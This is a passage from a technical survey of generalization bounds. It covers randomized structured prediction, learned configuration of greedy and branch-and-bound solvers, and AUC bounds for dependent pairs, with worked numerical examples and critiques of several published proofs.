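The full theorem bounds the noisy rule's population risk by the training loss plus five terms. The table evaluates them for 10,000 lists with a million candidates each, 40,000 features, ten non-zero weights of size 2 (so ‖w‖² = 40), β = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. For these values, n′ is 5,895. In the last column, the complexity within a cell comes from the hyperplane count. That count holds for every possible sample, so the factor of 3 in the last row becomes 1. The last row also includes the union bound over sample sizes.

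| What the term covers | Term in the theorem | As printed | Recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that defeats the margin | ‖w‖²/n | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| New lists (PAC-Bayes) | √((‖w‖² ln(2nd/‖w‖²) + ln(2n/δ))/(2(n − 1))) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Samples without a bad enough output | 1/√n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Complexity within a cell | max(1/ln(1/β), 32‖w‖²) · √(s ln(d + 1) ln³(n + 1)/n) | 3,683 | 0.23 |
| Choice of cell | 3√((s(ln d + 2 ln(nr)) + ln(4/δ))/n) | 0.72 | 0.17 |

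Most of the printed bound therefore comes from adding up complexities within a cell, and the union bound over orderings contributes little.

### Could one do without the union bound?

One could also draw the samples for all cells in advance, treat them together as a single data set, and apply the Rademacher theorem once. Write a for the logarithm of the number of cells (and sample sizes) and b for the logarithm of the number of loss vectors within a cell. Massart's lemma then has to cover at most e^(a+b) loss vectors. Leaving out the small terms in δ, the two methods give

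$$\sqrt{\frac{2b}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{a}{2n}}\quad\text{(with the union bound)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2(a+b)}{n}}\quad\text{(without it)}.$$

The union bound gives the smaller result when b is less than 9/16 of a. In the example, a is 581 and b is 255, and the union bound lowers the total only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40 with the terms in δ included. Its advantage is largest when the loss hardly varies within a cell. If the loss doesn't vary at all, b is 0 and the union bound halves the leading term.

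In *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025), the outcome is also constant within each region of weight space. But the regions depend on the random training instances, so the proof applies Massart's lemma across regions instead of a union bound.

### What the other two assumptions buy

Besides the ordering assumption, the theorem has two assumptions about what the proposal distribution produces.

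The maximal-distortion assumption requires a sampled output to be completely wrong (distortion 1) with probability at least 1 − β. If every wrong output has distortion 1 and there are at least two candidates, uniform sampling satisfies this with β = 1/2. For trees with v nodes, when the distortion is the share of wrong edges, Honorio and Jaakkola give β = (v − 2)/(v − 1), which approaches 1 for long sentences. They also give β = 1/2 for sets of fixed size, but this is wrong for the case in their own experiments, choosing 4 elements out of 15. Only 330 of the 1,365 possible sets share no element with the correct one, so β is 0.76.

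The low-norm assumption requires the average of Δ/‖Δ‖₁ over the proposal distribution to have length at most 1/(2√n). This keeps the correct output's average lead small compared with the margin, so a sampled output has some chance of violating the margin. In both of Honorio and Jaakkola's examples, the assumption holds if each input has at least 4n possible parts, which is 40,000 parts per input for 10,000 training lists. The proof needs only a length of at most 1/(2‖w‖), for which 4‖w‖² parts would be enough, or 160 in the numerical example.

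Most of Honorio and Jaakkola's examples for these two assumptions use uniform sampling. A uniform distribution doesn't depend on w, so each list has only one proposal distribution and the bound doesn't need a union over orderings. Greedy search does depend on w, but they don't show that it satisfies the other two assumptions in general. They do show that if a proposal distribution satisfies the distortion assumption, a distribution close to it does too, with a larger β.

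### A flaw that makes the theorem vacuous

The proof uses the two assumptions to show that the sampled outputs are bad enough. Let p be the probability that one sampled output either has distortion below 1 or meets its margin. The largest loss among n′ independent outputs is 1 unless all of them are of this kind, so its expectation is at least 1 − p^(n′). The noisy rule's loss is at most 1, so it exceeds the expected training loss by at most p^(n′). Honorio and Jaakkola choose n′ to make this bound 1/√n.

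They need an upper bound on p for this. The distortion is below 1 with probability at most β, and the output meets its margin with probability at most q = exp(−1/(32‖w‖²)). They conclude that p is at most the larger of β and q, but the correct bound is β + q. If half of the outputs are completely wrong and meet their margins, while the other half are partly right and violate theirs, then β and q can both be 1/2 although p is 1.

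One repair is to use the sum and allow only weight vectors that keep it below 1, which means ‖w‖ < 0.21 when β = 1/2. But the repaired proof shows that the expected training loss is at least 1 − 1/√n on every list, for every permitted w. The theorem then adds 1/√n, and its last two terms cover the difference between the expected and actual training loss. Its right-hand side is therefore at least 1 whenever the limit on the sampling error holds, so the theorem is vacuous for any number of lists.

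Honorio and Jaakkola treat lists with a training loss of 0 separately. This doesn't give a smaller bound if β + q is below 1, because every list then has a completely wrong candidate that violates its margin, so no list has a training loss of 0. An informative theorem would have to compare the sampled maximum with the noisy rule's actual loss instead of with 1. The two-level argument is unaffected because it bounds only the sampling error.

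Their experiments still suggest that random sampling is useful. On synthetic problems with 100 training examples, training against random outputs took 10 to 39 percent as long as training against all outputs. Average test distortion fell from 61 to 56 percent for trees, from 45 to 39 percent for directed acyclic graphs, and from 45 to 30 percent for sets. These problems had at most 105 features, all with non-zero weights in the rule that generated the data, so they don't meet the theorem's sparsity condition.

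### Hidden variables

In some tasks, the training data leave out part of the structure. Machine translation data, for example, may pair a sentence with its translation without showing which words correspond. *Learning latent variable structured prediction models with Gaussian perturbations* (Bello and Honorio, 2018) extends the method to such hidden variables. Its rule scores pairs of an output and a hidden value, and the correct output's score is its highest over all hidden values. An output now violates its margin if the correct output leads by at most 1.

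This makes the loss within a cell more complicated, because each margin condition involves every hidden value. Adding up the complexities would multiply the bound by the number of hidden values, which may be exponential. Bello and Honorio reduce this factor to the square root of a logarithm by concatenating the features for all hidden values into one vector and using weights that select the best hidden value.

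As written, that step picks the same hidden value for every list, although the best one may differ between lists. Counting hyperplanes avoids this problem and gives the same logarithmic dependence. With K hidden values per list, there are at most n·n′·K hyperplanes, which adds about s ln K to the logarithm. In the numerical example, a million hidden values would raise the complexity term within a cell from 0.23 to 0.28.

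The preprint repeats the mistaken bound on p. In the version published at NIPS, Bello and Honorio replace the maximum with the sum and limit the length of w accordingly, but their theorem is then vacuous for the reason given above. One NIPS referee called the proofs "quite involved" and had not checked all of them carefully.

The published experiments compare training times and test errors on small synthetic problems. "Exact" prediction searches all outputs and hidden values, while "sampled" prediction searches only a random set. Sampled training here computes the margin over a larger, simpler set of hidden values, because maximising over the original set is hard.

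| Problem | Training time, sampled (all = 1,000) | Test distortion, trained on all | Sampled training, exact prediction | Sampled training, sampled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 44 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 22% |
| Acyclic graphs | 63 | 21% | 20% | 28% |
| Sets | 75 | 6% | 6% | 18% |

Sampling during training cut the time required by over 90 percent with no visible loss of accuracy, but sampling at prediction time raised the error considerably.

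Bello and Honorio also matched 18 body keypoints between pairs of video frames, with a hidden variable for rotation and scaling. They trained their method on 120 pairs. On the other 67 pairs, it got an average of 6.98 keypoints wrong, compared with 8.47 and 8.69 for two earlier methods. The earlier methods had neither the hidden variable nor the coordinate feature that came with it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. The hidden variable had only 81 possible values, and another referee objected that such small hidden spaces are easy to search completely.

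### Later work

Bello's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Structured Prediction*, includes the result on hidden variables, then covers the minimum number of examples structured prediction needs and when exact label recovery is possible. Ghoshal and Honorio's 2018 theorem still includes the number of orderings but needs no union bound, because its noise distribution doesn't depend on the weights.

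Other work on structured prediction reaches a logarithmic dependence on the number of labellings without using orderings. *Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (2021) considers outputs that split into factors, each involving a few labels. An earlier bound by Cortes and colleagues grew with the square root of the number of labellings per factor. The 2021 proof treats the score of each labelling of each factor as a separate data point for one linear function. The number of labellings therefore affects only the size of this data set, and the bound depends logarithmically on that size.

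## What if the scores steer an algorithm instead of producing one ranking?

When scores steer an algorithm, the loss measures the algorithm's final output, such as the total value of the items it packs into a knapsack or the time it takes to solve a problem. The loss still depends on the weights only through comparisons between scores, so we can again count the distinct outcomes and apply Massart's lemma. But each choice the algorithm makes can change which candidates it compares next, so the count has to cover every comparison that could arise under some setting of the weights. This adds little to the count for simple greedy algorithms. For solvers that make thousands of choices in a row, the worst-case count is so large that we have to measure the number of outcomes on data to get a useful bound.

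### Greedy algorithms with one parameter

Gupta and Roughgarden study greedy algorithms that repeatedly score all remaining objects, take the one with the highest score, and use a fixed rule to decide what to do with it. For the knapsack problem, the fixed rule is to pack the item if it still fits. The scoring rule has one parameter ρ, and an object's score must vary continuously with ρ. For example, the score value/size^ρ ranks items by value at ρ = 0 and by value per unit of size at ρ = 1.

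Suppose there are three items: A with value 8 and size 4, B with value 6 and size 2, and C with value 5 and size 1. B and C tie when 2^ρ = 6/5, or ρ ≈ 0.263. A and C tie at ρ ≈ 0.339, and A and B at ρ ≈ 0.415. These three ties split the parameter line into four intervals.

| ρ | Order | Value packed, capacity 4 | Value packed, capacity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.263 | A, B, C | 8 | 13 |
| 0.263 to 0.339 | A, C, B | 8 | 13 |
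| 0.339 to 0.415 | C, A, B | 11 | 13 |
| above 0.415 | C, B, A | 11 | 11 |

Only four of the six orders occur, because B never comes first. The logarithm of the score is ln(value) − ρ ln(size), which is linear in the two features ln(value) and −ln(size), with weights 1 and ρ. B's size is the geometric mean of the other two sizes, but its value is below the geometric mean of the other two values (about 6.32). Its log score is therefore always below the average of the other two log scores.

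Two numbers describe how complicated such a family of algorithms is. The first, κ, is the largest number of values of ρ at which two objects with different attributes can tie, which is 1 for the knapsack scores. The second, β, is the largest number of different attribute values that one object can take while the algorithm runs. The attributes of a knapsack item never change, so β is also 1.

The independent set problem gives an example with a larger β. The goal is to choose a set of vertices in a graph with the largest total weight, such that no two are adjacent. A greedy algorithm can score each vertex by weight/(1 + degree)^ρ, where the degree is the number of neighbours. An adaptive version recounts the degrees after every choice, using only the vertices still available. In a graph with n vertices, a degree can take n different values, so β is at most n.

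### Counting the intervals

Take s training instances with n objects each (s and n correspond to the earlier n and r). Each object has at most β attribute values, so there are at most snβ combinations of an object and an attribute value, and at most (snβ)² pairs of combinations. Each pair ties at no more than κ values of ρ, and by continuity its order can't change between ties. Marking all these ties on the parameter line splits it into at most

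$$(sn\beta)^2\kappa+1$$

intervals. (If two scores can touch without crossing, the convention for ties may add a one-point interval at the tie, which at most doubles the number of division points.)

Within an interval, every comparison that could arise has a fixed outcome. Two values of ρ from the same interval therefore lead to the same first choice on each instance. That choice leaves the same objects with the same attributes, so the second choice is also the same, and so on until the end. The outputs and losses are therefore identical. This holds even though later choices depend on earlier ones, because the count includes every attribute value that any ρ could produce.

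Gupta and Roughgarden state their result in terms of the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued losses. A family of algorithms shatters s instances if we can set a threshold for each instance such that, for every subset of the instances, some ρ has a loss above the threshold on exactly that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. All values of ρ in one interval produce the same subset, so shattering s instances requires

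$$2^s\le (sn\beta)^2\kappa+1 .$$

The left side grows exponentially in s and the right side only quadratically, so s is at most O(log(κβn)). For knapsacks with 100 items, the inequality fails from s = 23 onwards, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 22. Since items compete only with others in the same knapsack, we can replace (sn)² with sn(n − 1)/2, which lowers the bound to 16. For losses between 0 and H, by a standard theorem, a constant times (H/ε)²(D + ln(1/δ)) instances are enough to limit the gap to ε, where D is the pseudo-dimension.

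We can get an explicit bound by putting the interval count directly into Massart's lemma, without using the pseudo-dimension. With 10,000 knapsacks of 100 items, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, there are at most 49.5 million intervals and the gap is at most 0.072. The adaptive independent set algorithm on graphs with 100 vertices has 10,000 times as many pairs, but the bound rises only to 0.086.

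The same argument applies to several related algorithms. Running the greedy algorithm with q different values of ρ and keeping the best result gives a pseudo-dimension of O(q log(κβn)). Local search, which improves a solution by exchanging up to k objects at a time, has a pseudo-dimension of O(k log(κβn)) under the corresponding definitions of κ and β.

Gupta and Roughgarden also apply the result to the 2016 auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission bought back broadcasting licences. A greedy rule determined the order in which television stations left the auction, favouring stations with high value and penalising those that interfered with many others. The designers chose the exact formula by trial and error on synthetic examples. The small pseudo-dimension helps justify this choice after the fact, provided the examples were representative.

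### Why a fine grid has no guarantee

A common way to tune a parameter is to try a grid of values fixed in advance. Suppose half the knapsacks in the example have capacity 4 and half have capacity 5. With ρ between 0.339 and 0.415, the algorithm packs an average value of 12, compared with 10.5 for lower ρ and 11 for higher ρ. The grid 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 misses this best interval. A grid with steps of 0.1 would hit it, but if B's value were 6.32 instead of 6, the best interval would be about 0.001 wide.

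A grid of values for ρ is a finite class, so the union bound gives a generalisation guarantee for every value on it. But some value on the grid must also be nearly as good as the best ρ, and nothing guarantees that. Such a guarantee usually comes from a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast performance can change with the parameter. Greedy algorithms don't satisfy one, because a tiny change in ρ can reverse one comparison and so change every later choice. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that a grid might work for algorithms that choose the next object at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores.

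The proof also provides an exact training algorithm. We list all the ties, sort them, and test one value of ρ from each interval between them. This finds the lowest empirical risk over all values of ρ. It takes polynomial time if κ and β are polynomial in n and the greedy algorithm does too. For 1,000 knapsacks with 100 items each, there are up to 4.95 million ties. Passing a tie can change the result only on the knapsack that contains the two tied items, so each step needs only one new run.

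### Solvers that branch

Exact solvers for integer programs make many more choices than a greedy algorithm. Suppose each of n variables must be 0 or 1 and the goal is to maximise a linear objective. Branch and bound first solves a relaxed problem in which the variables may take any value between 0 and 1. If the solution contains fractions, the solver picks a variable and creates two subproblems, with that variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It drops a subproblem if the relaxation has no solution, has a solution without fractions, or can't improve on the best solution found so far. The subproblems form a search tree, and a poor choice of variables can make this tree enormous.

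The solver can choose a variable by calculating how much the relaxed objective would fall in each of the two subproblems. A common score is μ times the smaller fall plus (1 − μ) times the larger one. If branching on x would cause falls of 9 and 1, and branching on y would cause two falls of 4, x scores 9 − 8μ and y scores 4. The solver branches on x when μ is below 0.625 and on y when it is above. Researchers have recommended 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1 for μ, and the open-source solver SCIP uses 5/6 for every problem.

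*Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) proves that a fixed set of values for μ can fail badly. For any a < b between 1/3 and 1/2 and any even n of at least 6, the paper constructs a distribution of problems on which every μ between a and b produces a tree of constant size. For every other μ, the expected tree size grows at least in proportion to 2^((n−9)/4).

The construction uses equations of the form 2(x₁ + … + x_k) = k with k odd. These have no solution in zeros and ones, but branch and bound needs exponentially many nodes to prove it. Each problem combines a large equation of this form with a separate one in three variables. The solver can stop once it proves either equation unsolvable, so it finishes quickly if it branches on the three variables first. The objective's coefficients determine the value of μ at which the solver switches from one equation to the other.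 The distribution gives equal probability to two problems, one hard for μ below a and the other hard for μ above b. The structure is the same as in the knapsack example, but the losses are exponential.

### How the count grows with the tree

If the solver branches on x instead of y, it then solves different subproblems and compares different scores. Balcan and colleagues therefore count the possible trees level by level. They assume at first that the scores at a node depend only on the path from the root to that node, which is true of the score above.

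Suppose that all μ in some interval produce the same tree down to a certain level. At each node of that level, the scores of the candidate variables are fixed linear functions of μ. Each of these at most n lines can be the highest on only one interval, so one node adds at most n − 1 division points. Level i has at most 2^(i−1) nodes and thus splits each existing interval into at most 2^(i−1)n parts. Multiplying over all n levels gives at most

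$$2^{n(n-1)/2}\,n^n$$

intervals for one problem. The logarithm of this number grows like n², and so does the pseudo-dimension.

The solver may drop a subproblem because of a solution it found elsewhere in the tree, and which solutions it has found may depend on μ. The proof avoids this dependence by counting the trees of a modified solver that never drops subproblems for this reason. Every path in the real tree also occurs in the modified one. If two values of μ produce the same modified tree, the real solver makes the same choices for both.

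Some popular scores do depend on the rest of the tree, such as those that average the falls observed earlier in the search. For these, Balcan and colleagues stop the solver when the tree reaches K nodes. If the score is a weighted sum of d such scores, then at most n^(2(K+1)) hyperplanes divide the weight space for one problem, and the pseudo-dimension is O(dK log n + d log d). This bound grows linearly with the node limit K.

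Real problems produce far fewer intervals, which makes exact training practical. Balcan and colleagues ran the commercial solver CPLEX once for each possible tree and averaged the tree sizes over 100 or 500 problems of each type. The best μ was close to 1 for facility location, clustering and one type of auction. On another type of auction, the same value produced trees three times as large as the best μ did. They also computed a bound from the observed outcomes, using the proof of Massart's lemma but keeping the actual length of each loss vector instead of replacing it with the largest possible length. This bound was considerably tighter than the worst-case one.

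### Performance curves with few pieces

Many intervals may still have nearly equal losses, and *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2020) uses this to reduce the count further. For one problem, the performance curve is the loss as a function of the parameter μ. With a branching rule, the loss is the tree size divided by the cap K, and the curve is constant on each interval. If a curve has the five values 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.70, a simpler curve with the two values 0.315 and 0.70 is never off by more than 0.015.

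Let fᵢ be the performance curve of training problem i, and let gᵢ be a simpler curve that is within Δᵢ of fᵢ at every μ. For either value of the random sign σᵢ,

$$\sigma_i f_i(\mu)\le \sigma_i g_i(\mu)+\Delta_i .$$

Adding these inequalities, taking the supremum over μ, averaging over the signs and dividing by s gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(f)\le \mathrm{Rad}_S(g)+\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^s\Delta_i .$$

If each simpler curve has at most j pieces, it has at most j − 1 jumps, so the s curves together divide the parameter line into at most s(j − 1) + 1 intervals. By the plain form of Massart's lemma, the generalisation gap is then at most

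$$\frac2s\sum_{i=1}^s\Delta_i+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(s(j-1)+1)}{s}}$$

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky training set.

Using more pieces (a larger j) reduces the approximation error but increases the complexity. Balcan and colleagues give each j a share 6δ/(πj)² of the total failure probability δ, so that the best j can be chosen after seeing the data. The shares add up to δ, so by the union bound the guarantee holds for all j at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For a curve with t pieces, a dynamic program finds the smallest possible error with j pieces in time proportional to jt².

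### The solver experiments

Balcan and colleagues tested this bound on CPLEX, using integer programs that determine the winners of auctions in which buyers bid on bundles of goods. The "regions" generator produced auctions whose programs had about 400 variables, and the "arbitrary" generator produced auctions whose programs had about 200. The parameter mixed two scores. In two of the three experiments, these were the larger fall and the smaller fall. In the other, they were the product of the falls and a fixed mixture that gave the larger fall a weight of 1/6 and the smaller a weight of 5/6. The table compares the training set sizes needed to limit the gap to 0.1 with 99 percent confidence. The worst-case bound uses n^(2(K+1)) as the number of pieces.

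| Experiment | Cap K on tree size | Logarithm of worst-case pieces | Most pieces observed | Reduction in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, larger and smaller fall | 7,314 | 87,655 | 2,224 | 700 times |
| Arbitrary, larger and smaller fall | 6,341 | 67,204 | 2,214 | 500 times |
| Arbitrary, product and fixed mixture | 2,931 | 31,069 | 296 | 250 times |

In the first experiment, the worst-case bound requires 70 million training problems and the new bound requires about 100,000. The new bound also uses another 6,000 problems to estimate the average approximation error. Allowing for error in this estimate adds 0.05 to the new bound regardless of the number of training problems, so the worst-case bound is smaller beyond about 100 million training problems.

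The 2018 count for scores that depend only on the path to a node gives a better bound than the worst-case one in this comparison. It applies here because all the scores in these experiments are of that kind. Its logarithm is about 57,700 for 400 variables and 14,900 for 200. Compared with this count, the reductions are by factors of about 460, 110 and 120.

At a target of 0.1, most of the reduction in training problems comes from measuring the number of pieces rather than from approximating the curves. In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues compute a simpler bound that uses the largest number of pieces observed in the 6,000 problems, without approximating the curves. For the first experiment, this bound needs about 106,000 training problems to reach 0.1, almost the same as the full method. Approximation helps more when there is less data. To limit the gap to 0.25 in that experiment, the full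 method needs 1,500 problems and the simpler bound needs 6,700.

### Why the approximation must hold everywhere

The theorem requires the simpler curve to be close at every parameter value. It isn't enough for the average distance to be small, as a counterexample of Balcan and colleagues shows. In it, the loss of parameter μ on problem x is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu x)\big),$$

where x is a large number and μ ranges over a very short interval. The simpler curve is the constant 1/2, which has complexity 0. The integral of the distance between the two curves is small.

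Yet the complexity of the original losses can be as large as 1/2, the value for a class that can produce every pattern of 0/1 losses. If the numbers x₁, x₂, … grow fast enough, each cosine completes many cycles while the previous one hardly changes. We can then choose μ digit by digit so that every loss is near 1 or near 0, matching the random signs.

As stated, the example has a small integral only because the parameter interval is short. Within the interval, the loss's average distance from 1/2 is about 0.32. But we can extend the interval to [0, 1] and set the loss to 1/2 at the new parameter values. This makes the average distance small too, without lowering the complexity. A training method that searches the whole range may select the few values of μ at which the losses match the noise.

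### Solvers with several kinds of choices

Modern solvers also use scores to decide which subproblem to examine next and which cutting planes to add. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that excludes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, by Cheng and Basu, bounds the gap for all these choices together.

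Suppose the algorithm makes only one kind of choice, using a linear rule with W weights to pick the best of at most r candidates, M times in a row. The first choice leads to at most r situations, the next to at most r², and so on. Each pair of candidates in each situation gives a tie hyperplane, so s problems give at most sr^(M+1)/2 hyperplanes. For M = 1 this is the earlier count for ranked lists. With 10,000 problems, 10 weights, 20 candidates per choice and δ = 0.05, the earlier bound on the number of cells then gives the following limits on the gap.

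| Choices per problem | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | above 1 |

The number of situations grows exponentially with M, but its logarithm grows only in proportion to M. With d kinds of choices and at most r_k candidates for kind k, Cheng and Basu prove that the pseudo-dimension is

$$O\big(WM(\log r_1+\dots+\log r_d)\big).$$

An earlier bound had an additional term, W log W, which is larger than the remaining term only if there are more weights than possible sequences of choices. Removing it can matter for a rule that makes one or two choices using many features, but it makes little difference for a solver that makes thousands of choices.

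Their extension to neural networks is more important in practice, because many recent methods use a network to calculate the scores. Consider a network with L hidden layers and U hidden units, each of which outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or 0 if the sum is negative. With the inputs fixed, the score is a polynomial function of the weights within each of finitely many regions. Two candidates now tie on a curved surface instead of a hyperplane. But N polynomials of degree at most b in W variables, with b at least 1 and N at least W, have at most

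$$2\left(\frac{2eNb}{W}\right)^{W}$$

combinations of signs, so the logarithm still grows like W ln N. For one kind of choice, the pseudo-dimension is O(LW(M log r + log U)), roughly L times the bound for a linear rule. Even a small network with 10,000 weights therefore needs far more than 10,000 training problems for a useful guarantee.

The bound is smaller if the network makes only a few of the decisions. Solvers often add most of their cutting planes before they start branching. If a network selects at most c of r possible cuts in each of R rounds at this stage, and fixed rules make all other choices, the pseudo-dimension is O(LW(cR log r + log U)), which does not depend on the size of the search tree.

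Cheng and Basu also give a data-dependent version. Solvers usually stop long before making the maximum number of choices, so far fewer situations are possible than the worst case allows. Cheng and Basu count the combinations of a situation and a candidate that can arise on the training problems, use this count to bound the number of regions in weight space, and apply Massart's lemma. In the example with 100 choices, a million possible comparisons per problem would give a bound of 0.24 instead of 0.76. The count must include situations reached by any weight vector, not just the trained one, and finding them all may take much more computation than training.

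### When the ties are hidden inside an optimisation

In all these cases, we can write the equation for a tie. This is harder when the parameter affects the outcome only through another optimisation. In ridge regression, for example, a penalty parameter α determines which coefficients minimise the training error plus α times their squared length. The loss is the error of these coefficients on separate validation data, and α doesn't appear in its formula.

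Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, bound the number of regions for such problems with several parameters. Earlier general results covered only one parameter because their proofs followed the solutions along curves, which become higher-dimensional surfaces when there are more parameters. Le and colleagues instead write the condition "the loss is below this threshold" as a logical formula made of polynomial inequalities and the phrases "there exists" and "for all". For example, "these coefficients are optimal" can be written as "for all other coefficients, the training objective is at least as large".

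Quantifier elimination, a method from algebra, converts this formula into an equivalent one that contains only polynomial inequalities in the tuning parameters, and it bounds the number and degree of these polynomials. The polynomials make the boundaries between regions explicit, so counting their sign combinations bounds the pseudo-dimension as before. The number of polynomials can be exponential in the number of coefficients that the inner optimisation fits, so even its logarithm grows with the size of the fitted model. Le and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the pseudo-dimension when the training and validation objectives are the same, and it matches their upper bound in some cases.

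## What changes when the training comparisons share items?

When training comparisons share items, the number of items limits how much we can learn about new items, however many pairs those items form. A pool of m items has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, but at most m/2 of them can be chosen without reusing an item. If every comparison pairs a positive item with a negative one, the effective sample size is roughly the size of the smaller class.

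The earlier bounds avoid this problem because they count independent lists rather than pairs. Some datasets, however, have no separate lists. For example, a bank that ranks loan applicants has one pool of past borrowers and can compare every borrower who repaid with every borrower who defaulted. This pool would count as a single list under the theorem for independent lists, and treating each pair as its own list would break the independence assumption.

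### Bipartite ranking and the AUC

In bipartite ranking, each item is positive or negative and a scoring rule should put the positives first. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive item outscores a random negative one. (The letters stand for "area under the ROC curve". That curve plots the share of positives above a score threshold against the share of negatives above it.) With m₊ positives and m₋ negatives, the empirical AUC is the share of pairs in the right order,

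$$\hat A(w)=\frac1{m_+m_-}\sum_{i=1}^{m_+}\sum_{j=1}^{m_-}\mathbf 1\big[\langle w,x_i^+\rangle>\langle w,x_j^-\rangle\big],$$

where a tie counts as half. The population AUC, A(w), is its expected value. The corresponding loss is 1 minus the AUC.

A sample of 100 positives and 10,000 negatives forms a million pairs. If the pairs were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the empirical AUC of a fixed rule within 0.0014 of the population AUC, with 95 percent confidence. If half of all positives in the population outscore every negative and the other half score below every negative, the population AUC is 0.5, and the empirical AUC is the share of the 100 sampled positives that belong to the high-scoring half. It lies within 0.0014 of 0.5 only if exactly 50 of them do, which has a probability of 8 percent, so the nominal 95 percent interval misses the population AUC 92 percent of the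 time. The standard deviation of the empirical AUC is 0.05, a hundred times the 0.0005 that independent pairs would give.

This is the worst case. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) quotes two limits on the variance from the statistical literature, an upper limit of A(1 − A)/min(m₊, m₋) and a lower limit of A(1 − A)/(m₊m₋), the value for independent pairs. But a rule with no ties and an AUC strictly between 0 and 1 can't reach the lower limit if there are at least two items of each kind. To reach it, every positive would have to beat the same share of negatives, so some negatives would lose to all positives and the rest to none. In the example, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.029 for a useless rule, whose scores have the same distribution in both classes.

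For a guarantee that holds for any distribution, Agarwal and colleagues apply McDiarmid's inequality to the items instead of the pairs. Replacing one positive changes the empirical AUC by at most 1/m₊, and replacing one negative changes it by at most 1/m₋. For a rule fixed in advance, this gives

$$P\big(|\hat A(w)-A(w)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\left(-2\,\frac{m_+m_-}{m_++m_-}\,\varepsilon^2\right).$$

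The fraction m₊m₋/(m₊ + m₋) replaces the sample size. It is at least half the size of the smaller class but less than the full size. In the example it is 99, and the error is 0.136. Doubling the positives to 200 would raise the fraction to 196, whereas increasing the negatives to a million would leave it just under 100.

### Counting patterns on a grid

For a rule chosen using the training data, Agarwal and colleagues record the results of all positive–negative comparisons in a single grid, with one row per positive and one column per negative. An entry is 1 if the positive scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and 1/2 if they tie. The bipartite rank-shatter coefficient, written B(m₊, m₋) here, is the largest number of different grids that the class of rules can produce on any m₊ positives and m₋ negatives.

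Many grids are impossible for any scoring rule. Suppose positive a beats negative x and loses to negative y, while positive b beats y and loses to x. Then a scores above x, x above b, b above y, and y above a, which is a contradiction. This grid and its mirror image are the 2 impossible grids among the 16 tie-free grids for two positives and two negatives. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some scoring rule can produce a larger grid exactly when that grid contains no impossible two-by-two grid.

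Their theorem uses a ghost sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did, and therefore counts grids with twice as many items of each kind:

$$P\Big(\sup_w|\hat A(w)-A(w)|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le 4\,B(2m_+,2m_-)\exp\left(-\frac{m_+m_-\,\varepsilon^2}{8(m_++m_-)}\right).$$

For linear rules with d features, each pair contributes one tie hyperplane, and B(m₊, m₋), counting ties, is at most (2em₊m₋/d)^d. With 10 features, the logarithm of this bound for the doubled sample is 145.9 in the example, and the theorem limits the gap to 3.5, which is vacuous. With one feature, a rule can produce only three grids (ascending, descending or all tied), but the limit is still 0.67.

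Agarwal and colleagues call the bound too loose for quantitative predictions. They trained linear rules with 16 features on synthetic data and compared the curves of the bound and the test AUC as the training set grew. For 300 positives and 300 negatives, the bound allows an error of 3.2 at 99 percent confidence. They argue that the two curves have the same shape, which suggests that the theorem depends on the sample size in the right way. This is weak support, since many formulas that shrink with the sample size would produce a similar curve.

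### Splitting the pairs into independent groups

The pairs can also be divided into groups in which no two pairs share an item. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, illustrate this with two positives and three negatives. The six pairs form three groups of two:

| Group | Partner of positive 1 | Partner of positive 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative 1 | Negative 2 |
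| 2 | Negative 2 | Negative 3 |
| 3 | Negative 3 | Negative 1 |

The pairs within each group are independent. In general, max(m₊, m₋) groups of min(m₊, m₋) pairs are enough to cover all the pairs. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds and Non-IID Data* traces the idea to Hoeffding's work of 1948 and 1963. Later researchers expressed it through graph colouring. Each pair is a point, two points are connected if their pairs share an item, and connected points get different colours. The pairs of any one colour then form a group of independent pairs.

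Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, built a version of Rademacher complexity on such groups. A pair may belong to several groups C_j with weights ω_j that add up to 1 for each pair. The smallest possible total weight of all groups is the fractional chromatic number, χ. For N pairs with losses ℓ_i(w) between 0 and 1, the empirical fractional Rademacher complexity is

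$$\mathrm{Rad}^*_S=\frac1N\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sum_j\omega_j\,\sup_w\sum_{i\in C_j}\sigma_i\,\ell_i(w),$$

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}^*_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\chi\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Usunier and colleagues include the factor of 2 in the definition. The supremum is inside the sum over groups because the random swaps are valid only for independent pairs. If two pairs share an item, swapping one pair with its ghost copy changes the other pair too.

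For positive–negative pairs, N is m₊m₋ and χ is max(m₊, m₋), so the effective sample size N/χ is the size of the smaller class. This is at least as large as McDiarmid's fraction, and twice as large when the classes are the same size.

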